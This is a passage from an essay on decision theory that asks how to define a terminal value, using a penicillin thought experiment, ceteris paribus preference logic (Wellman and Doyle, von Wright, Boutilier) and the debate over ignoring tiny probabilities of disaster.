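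An older experiment found a change in the opposite direction. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew in order to get a certificate that the researchers had promised them, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were in the classroom and there were no certificates to win:

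| | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 8.6% |
| Surprised with a certificate | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

The usual explanation is that the promise led the children to see drawing as a means to a certificate.

Both experiments are versions of the landslide test, because the researchers take away the reward and see whether people continue. This makes them more informative than Rokeach's rankings. They support the view that an activity can become more or less of an end for someone, and they identify some of the causes. But taking away one reward can leave other benefits in place. The people with the pictures may have continued because they would otherwise have been bored, and the children may have drawn to please a teacher.

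Experiments like these also can't define a terminal value, because the researchers had to decide beforehand what would count as doing something for its own sake. Psychologists who study intrinsic motivation usually measure enjoyment, or time spent on an activity without pay. These measures make sense for drawing, but they would miss the brother who sits by his sick sister's bed. He doesn't enjoy sitting there, and he would gladly stop as soon as she recovered. He values her life for its own sake, and to test that we would have to ask what he would still do for her if he could expect nothing else from her recovery.

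## Limiting the definition to realistically probable outcomes

The brother might one day have to decide what he would do for a sister who could give him nothing in return, but he will never face a case in which her recovery from pneumonia leads to a black hole. So perhaps the first definition is too strict, and a terminal value only has to be desirable across the *realistic range*, the set of background circumstances probable enough to take into account. Her survival would then qualify as a terminal value.

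People already seem to consider only realistically probable outcomes. J Thomas, commenting on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, assumed that the company selling the penicillin was not passing its profits to al-Qaeda. He would reconsider only if the mass media took such a claim seriously. A definition that matched this habit would be easy to use, but on its own the limit gives wrong answers about both the drug and the black hole.

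### Why probability is not enough

If the definition covers only realistically probable outcomes, the more reliable a means is, the more easily it is mistaken for a terminal value. If penicillin reliably cures this kind of pneumonia, giving it is desirable in every realistic circumstance, so penicillin counts as a terminal value. So do the car keys, for anyone whose supermarket always has chocolate. We could tell that the keys were only a means because an earthquake could stop them from getting us chocolate, but the limit excludes such cases.

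The limited definition has the opposite problem with the black hole in Yudkowsky's story. The brother knows the black hole will follow if he saves his sister, so for him it is as realistic as any other outcome. The limited definition therefore wrongly excludes her survival, just as the first one did.

Both problems disappear if we hold the other consequences fixed while we change the event itself:

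| What we hold fixed | What we change | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| She lives, Earth intact | He gives penicillin or withholds it | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| She dies, Earth intact | He gives penicillin or withholds it | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| He gives penicillin, Earth intact | She lives or dies | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| He withholds penicillin, Earth intact | She lives or dies | 1 − 0 = 1 |

However reliable penicillin is, he cares whether she gets it only because it affects whether she lives, but he cares whether she lives regardless of whether she gets it.

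### The combined definition

Putting the two tests together gives a better definition. Let b be a background, which describes everything else the agent cares about, including whatever the event A may lead to. Then A is a terminal value across a given realistic range if

U(A, b) − U(not A, b) > 0

for every b in the range that could occur both with A and without it. At least one such b has to exist, or an event that can never vary by itself would qualify automatically. If the difference is negative throughout, A is something the agent wants to avoid for its own sake. A background belongs to the range if it is probable enough either with A or without it, so the brother can't exclude a disaster merely because it would not happen if he let his sister die.

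Apart from the limit, this is close to a definition that Wellman and Doyle (1991) proposed for planning programs in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. Such programs usually divided outcomes into those that satisfied a goal and those that didn't. This is too crude even for a hungry monkey that wants bananas, because many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without. The monkey may get its bananas and then slip on a peel, or go without and win the state lottery ten years later. Wellman and Doyle instead call something a goal if the agent likes each outcome that has it at least as much as the otherwise identical outcome without it. It is a *strict* goal if the agent also likes having it better in at least one case. Other circumstances can make a goal irrelevant but can't reverse the preference.

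This is a form of preferential independence, a much weaker condition than separability, because only the sign of the difference has to stay the same. Some earlier planning programs gave every goal a fixed amount of utility, which Wellman and Doyle thought went far beyond what people ordinarily mean by having a goal.

They also note that achieving a goal doesn't necessarily raise expected utility, since it may have other consequences, as the sister's recovery does in the black hole story.

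### Which cases need the limit

Oddly, the black hole case doesn't need the limit to realistically probable outcomes. If we hold the destruction of the Earth fixed, she can't be alive next year, so there is no pair of outcomes to compare and the definition ignores that background. The earthquake case doesn't need the limit either. The earthquake outweighs her survival, but her survival still adds 1 whether or not the strangers die. Even for the man who thinks their deaths would taint her life, her survival adds 0.2 if they die.

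The limit matters when circumstances alter what the event is worth so much that the difference falls to zero or changes sign. Suppose that the infection can damage the sister's nervous system, and that her brother has these utilities:

| What the infection has done | She lives | She dies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting damage | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Destroyed her capacity for consciousness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
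| Left her with severe pain that no drug can relieve | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Unless the definition is limited to realistically probable outcomes, "my sister lives" is not a terminal value for him. Wellman and Doyle's weaker condition would allow the second row but not the third. If both kinds of damage are too improbable to count as realistic, her survival also meets the stricter condition.

The limit therefore has a narrower purpose than it had in the original proposal. Holding everything else fixed deals with disasters that are merely bad in themselves, however probable they are. With the limit, a person does not have to describe his end so carefully that it would still be worth having after every rare misfortune.

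### All else equal and all else normal

The phrase *ceteris paribus*, which philosophers and economists often attach to a preference, can mean either half of this definition. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, distinguish "all other things being equal" from "all other things being normal".

The reading in terms of equality goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded the modern logic of preference in the early 1960s. He held that someone who prefers one thing to another must keep that preference whether any further fact is true in both cases or false in both. In an example from van Benthem and colleagues, a woman prefers her raincoat to her umbrella, whether or not she has her boots. She would rather have the umbrella and the boots than the raincoat and no boots, but this doesn't break von Wright's rule, because the comparison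 also changes whether she has her boots.

Someone who prefers red wine to white unless she is eating fish has a different kind of preference. She wants white with fish, so her preference for red fails if it must hold whenever all else is equal. It survives if it must hold only when all else is normal, and a normal meal doesn't include fish. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that the equality reading is roughly a conjunction of normality readings. It requires her to prefer red with or without fish, whereas the normality reading doesn't specify what she prefers at unusual meals.

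The combined definition compares outcomes that are equal in all other respects, but only against normal backgrounds. Both requirements are needed because penicillin would count as a terminal value if the definition required only normal conditions, and a rare kind of nerve damage would decide what counts if it required only equality.

A much stronger definition would require every outcome with the event to be at least as good as every outcome without it. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, show why this doesn't work for anybody who wants two things. Suppose you rank every well-paid job at least as high as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours at least as high as every job with long hours. A well-paid job with long hours is then at least as good as a badly paid one with short hours because of the pay, and at most as good because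 of the hours, so you must rank the two equally. However many such wants you have, they allow only three grades of outcome: those that satisfy all of them, some of them, or none. A fanatic could have one end of this kind, but couldn't have two and treat one as more important.

Doyle and Wellman compare only outcomes that are alike in other respects, and they let the context determine what counts as alike. *What is ceteris paribus preference?* similarly adds a function that selects which pairs of alternatives are relevant to a comparison. In both accounts, the agent's ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what "all else" includes.

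A preference that holds with all else equal may still have a further reason behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic*, von Wright treated this as a separate matter, and called a preference *intrinsic* if it comes only from a person's own tastes and *extrinsic* if some outside reason explains it. The woman may prefer the raincoat because it keeps her drier. To find out, we would also have to hold fixed how dry she is.

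### What belongs to everything else

Wellman and Doyle use a raincoat to show how much depends on that choice. A man prefers to stay out of the rain, wants to wear his raincoat when he's in the rain but not otherwise, and wants his dog to have no fleas. If we describe outcomes by whether he is in the rain, whether he is wearing the raincoat, and whether the dog has fleas, then staying out of the rain and the dog's having no fleas are both goals. Neither wearing the raincoat nor going without it is a goal, because which one he prefers depends on whether he is in the rain.

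Suppose we describe the same outcomes by whether he is wearing the raincoat, whether the dog has fleas, whether he is out of the rain with the raincoat on, and whether he is out of the rain with it off. If he is indoors, taking off the raincoat also changes the last two facts, so all else is no longer equal and we can't make the comparison. Only the comparisons in the rain remain, and there he always prefers to wear it. Wearing a raincoat has become a goal, although his preferences haven't changed. A different set of facts would make not wearing one a goal.

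The raincoat example is one case of a general result. Wellman and Doyle prove that if neither an event nor its absence is a strict goal under some description, then either the event makes no difference under any description, or one description makes it a strict goal and another makes its absence a strict goal. But they also show that if an event is a goal under a description whose features can occur in every combination, it remains a goal however we redescribe the other features.

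When an event doesn't meet the definition, they suggest three repairs. The man can build the condition into the goal, wanting a raincoat *if* it is raining. He can look for a deeper goal, such as being dry. Or he can consider only the outcomes in which it rains, which amounts to choosing a realistic range. The last repair counts the raincoat as a goal, but it is still only a means, because it makes no difference if we hold fixed how dry and comfortable he is.

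The penicillin example requires the same care. If the background leaves out whether the sister lives, we can only compare prospects, and the penicillin seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in itself. If the background includes whether her brother will have a living sister next year, her survival can't vary while everything else stays the same. We need features that can vary independently, and enough of them that no further detail would change the utility of an outcome. We can use the brother's preferences to check whether a description is full enough, but not to choose between two full descriptions, so we have to decide which features to use before the definition can separate his ends from his means.

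### What the agent takes as settled

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier developed the normality part of the definition into a logic. In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994), he ranks possible situations twice, once by how much the agent likes them and once by how normal they are. The agent starts with the known facts, adds whatever is normally true when they hold, and takes as goals whatever is true in the best remaining situations.

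Suppose it usually rains when it is cloudy. The agent most wants a dry day without an umbrella. If it looked only at the best cloudy situations, it would leave the umbrella at home, since it doesn't rain in those. Boutilier has the agent first infer rain from the clouds. In the best rainy situations it has an umbrella, so having one becomes a goal. If it then learns that the day will be dry, the goal changes to leaving the umbrella behind, while both rankings stay the same.

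Another of Boutilier's examples shows that we can't take every known fact as settled. An office robot knows that the thermostat is on high. If it considers only situations in which everything it knows is true, the thermostat is on high in the best of them, so "thermostat on high" becomes a goal just because it is already the case. Boutilier avoids this by holding fixed only what the robot can't influence. The same precaution applies to the brother. If he is determined to give the penicillin and sure that it will work, his sister's death may be very improbable, but we should still compare it with her survival, because the limit should apply only to the background of the event whose value we are judging.

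Linguists have found that the verb "want" also depends on what people take as settled. In *Presupposition Projection and the Semantics of Attitude Verbs* (1992), Irene Heim considers a lecturer who says she wants to teach on Tuesdays and Thursdays next term. She would rather not teach at all, but she believes she will have to, and what she says is still true. On Heim's account, to want something is to prefer it to the alternative in the situations that one's beliefs leave open. More precisely, for each situation the lecturer thinks possible, she prefers the most similar situations in which she teaches on those days to the most similar ones in which she doesn't.

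This explains why the brother can truthfully say that he wants his sister to live without adding anything about black holes. But he can also truthfully say that he wants to give her penicillin, because Heim's comparison lets the drug's effects vary, and the most similar situation without the drug may be one in which she dies. "Want" in Heim's account therefore covers both means and ends, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about English. The account also applies only while the person is unsure of the outcome. Somebody who is certain that his sister will recover no longer wants her to in Heim's sense, but he surely still values her life for its own sake.

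### Ends for one decision

In practice, people often limit the range to a single decision. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends this in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992). He distinguishes *means objectives* from *fundamental objectives*, which state the essential reasons for caring about the decision at hand. To find them, we keep asking why an objective matters. For example, people choosing how to transport hazardous material may first aim to keep truck journeys short. When asked why, they may say that shorter journeys mean fewer accidents and lower costs. They may then notice that the shortest route passes through a large city, where an accident would expose more people, so shortening the journey doesn't reliably make it safer.

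Keeney stops asking when the answers go beyond what the available choices can affect. People have reasons to want good health, but the planners can choose a road without discussing the purpose of life. A fundamental objective in his sense may therefore be a means in some wider decision. A company might treat cost as fundamental when it chooses a route, although it wants the money it saves for other purposes. Keeney's method is a good way to avoid planning around the wrong means, and it doesn't require finding a terminal value.

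Savage's small worlds have a similar limitation. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he describes a man named Jones who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. In the simple analysis, these are three certain outcomes. But how much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets the long holiday he hopes for, and if someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money. A consequence in the small world is therefore an uncertain prospect in a larger one. If a convertible is worth 10 to Jones with the holiday and 2 without it, and he thinks the holiday is 75 per cent likely, the car's value in the small world should be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

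That 8 is an expected utility used as a utility in the small world. The substitution is harmless as long as the chance of a holiday doesn't depend on what Jones buys. If buying the convertible uses up the holiday money, the small world omits a fact that matters to his choice. Savage knew of no sharp rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might have to remain a matter of judgement and experience. He considered it absurd to plan one's entire life in advance, since nobody can even play chess that way.

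The chess program that scores a position where its search stops is doing what Jones does. Wellman and Doyle say that the appropriate score for such a position is the probability of winning from it. A position with a score of 0.8 is therefore not worth 0.8 for its own sake to a player who cares only about results. Once we hold fixed that she wins, it makes no difference whether she passed through that position or a worse one. This confirms the reply that only wins, losses and draws are terminal for such a player, however early she stops calculating. (Wellman and Doyle add that a game may itself be part of a tournament. In the last round, a draw may be as good as a win.)

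Chess also shows how a badly placed limit can mislead. If the search stops just after the program's queen captures a pawn, the program counts the extra pawn but does not detect that the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Programmers usually extend the search until such exchanges are over. The equivalent at the bedside would be to follow the penicillin's effects until the remaining uncertainties no longer depend on whether the brother gives it.

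### The price of ignoring a disaster

A person can define terminal values using only realistically probable outcomes and still consider improbable ones when making a decision. The brother can call his sister's survival a terminal value based on ordinary cases and still include every disaster when he calculates expected utility. The danger is that he will leave the unlikely disasters out of that calculation too.

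Suppose that the injection itself has a probability q of destroying the Earth, with the utility of −1000 from before, and that withholding it carries no such risk. If there is no disaster, she lives with probability 0.9. The expected utility of giving the drug is then

0.9 × (1 − q) − 1000 × q = 0.9 − 1000.9q

Withholding the drug is worth 0.3, so he should give it only if q is below 0.6/1000.9, or about 0.0006. If q is one in 2,000, giving the drug is worth about 0.4, and he should give it whether or not he counts the disaster. At one in 1,000 it is worth about −0.1, so ignoring the disaster leads him to the wrong choice. The earlier threshold of 1/1001 was higher because there the disaster followed her survival, which was possible even without the drug. At that threshold, giving the drug added a risk of 0.6/1001, also about 0.0006.

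No single probability threshold works for every disaster, because it is safe to ignore one only if its extra probability multiplied by the loss is smaller than the benefit. For a disaster worth −1,000,000, the threshold falls to about 0.0000006. The figure of −1000 also gives the sister's death more weight than other people's. If the brother counted each of eight billion deaths as he counts hers, the threshold would be about one in 13 billion.

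Proposed cut-offs vary enormously. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because he estimated that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying in the next day and disregards it. With this cut-off, the brother could safely ignore a disaster worth −1000 but not one worth −10,000. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), sets the threshold at around one in two quadrillion. The brother would then go wrong only over disasters more than a quadrillion times as bad as his sister's death.

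Boutilier's method gives normality priority over preference, without using a numerical cut-off. The agent first decides what to expect and then acts as if that were certain. If disasters from penicillin are abnormal, the agent ignores them even when their probability is one in a hundred, which gives the drug an expected value of about −9.1. Boutilier acknowledges that expected utility theory, by contrast, trades likelihood against value. Tan and Pearl's *Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994) also avoids exact numbers, but it lets surprising situations count if they are extremely good or bad. This seems better for a bedside decision, although it requires evaluating a remote possibility before deciding whether to ignore it.

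One of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested erring in the other direction, by first excluding every action whose chance of catastrophe exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the brother would refuse to give the drug at a risk of one in 5,000, even though giving it is still worth about 0.7 and withholding it about 0.3. The rule keeps him from ignoring a disaster, but it makes him too ready to let his sister die.

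The nerve damage is much safer to ignore. Let r be the probability that she will be left with severe pain if she lives, and suppose that otherwise she recovers fully. The desirability of her living is then (1 − r) × 1 + r × (−2) = 1 − 3r, which is positive as long as r is below one third. The brother can treat her survival as simply good at a risk of 10 or even 20 per cent and still make the right choice about the penicillin. The combined definition needs a limit only for alterations like this one, so the limit can often be generous without leading to bad choices. Alterations can also have extreme stakes, however. If he valued her living in such pain at −1000, the safe limit would be about one in 1,000.

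### Adding up small probabilities

A cut-off for single outcomes also fails, whatever the stakes, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose the brother ignores any outcome less likely than one in 1,000, and the injection has a one per cent chance of destroying the Earth within the next hundred days. If he distinguishes the outcomes by date, and every day is equally likely, each has a probability of one in 10,000 and he ignores them all. He can ignore good outcomes in the same way. If she has a 90 per cent chance of recovering during the next week, and he distinguishes the recoveries by minute, with each of the 10,080 minutes equally likely, each recovery has a probability of about one in 11,000.

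This is a problem for the principle that Nicholas Smith defends in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), at least if we apply it to finely described outcomes. Smith argues that in any decision, a rational agent need not consider outcomes below some small probability. Describing outcomes completely makes their utilities precise but also makes each outcome improbable, so the limit has to apply to the total probability of everything we leave out.

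We then need to know which outcomes to leave out, since many different collections have a small total probability. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) discusses *tail discounting*, a rule that lines up the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. Dividing a disaster by date makes no difference, because the parts stay together in the line. With a limit of one in 1,000, most of the one per cent risk still counts. But the rule takes no account of how bad the ignored outcomes are. It would let the brother ignore a disaster with a probability of 0.0008, even though the drug is then worth only about 0.1 and he ought to withhold it.

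Small risks also add up across decisions. A hospital that ignored an independent risk of 0.0008 for each of 2,000 patients would accept a roughly 80 per cent chance that at least one injection would cause the disaster.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) shows that never ignoring an outcome, however improbable, also causes problems. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then for one that multiplies the years by ten again and the probability by 0.999, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

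Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unwelcome features. It recommends giving up a sure good for a minute chance of something vast, recommends refusing an enormous improvement to avoid a minute increase in risk, or gives up the principle that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then the first is better than the third. So a person who ignores minute probabilities isn't obviously less rational than one who always acts on them. This supports a low cut-off like Monton's much better than one chosen for convenience. Doctors and engineers take risks like the brother's 0.0006 into account every day.

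### When the evidence changes

A definition that depends on a realistic range also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the brother ignores nerve damage while its probability is below five per cent. At first the doctors put the chance of severe pain at one per cent, so "my sister lives" is a terminal value across his realistic range. After a scan, they raise their estimate to 20 per cent. The pain is now inside the range, the difference it makes is −2, and her survival is no longer a terminal value. If someone invents a drug that relieves the pain, her survival becomes a terminal value again.

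Yet he has wanted the same things all along. His choice doesn't change either, because at 20 per cent the desirability of her living is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is still better than her death. It would be strange to tell him that his sister's life mattered for its own sake on Monday, stopped doing so on Tuesday when he saw the scan, and started again when the new drug arrived.

The scan adds a row that the brother had left out of his table, but it doesn't change any of the utilities already there. It shows that "my sister lives" was shorthand for what he wanted. "My sister lives without such pain" passes the test both before and after the scan, because a background in which the pain is unavoidable can no longer be used for comparison.

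A claim that something is a terminal value should therefore state the range of outcomes it covers. "She lives" is accurate enough for ordinary recoveries from pneumonia, and it is what anyone at the bedside would say. The longer description also covers survival with nerve damage, but it would need another clause to cover a sister who survived without pain and never regained consciousness.
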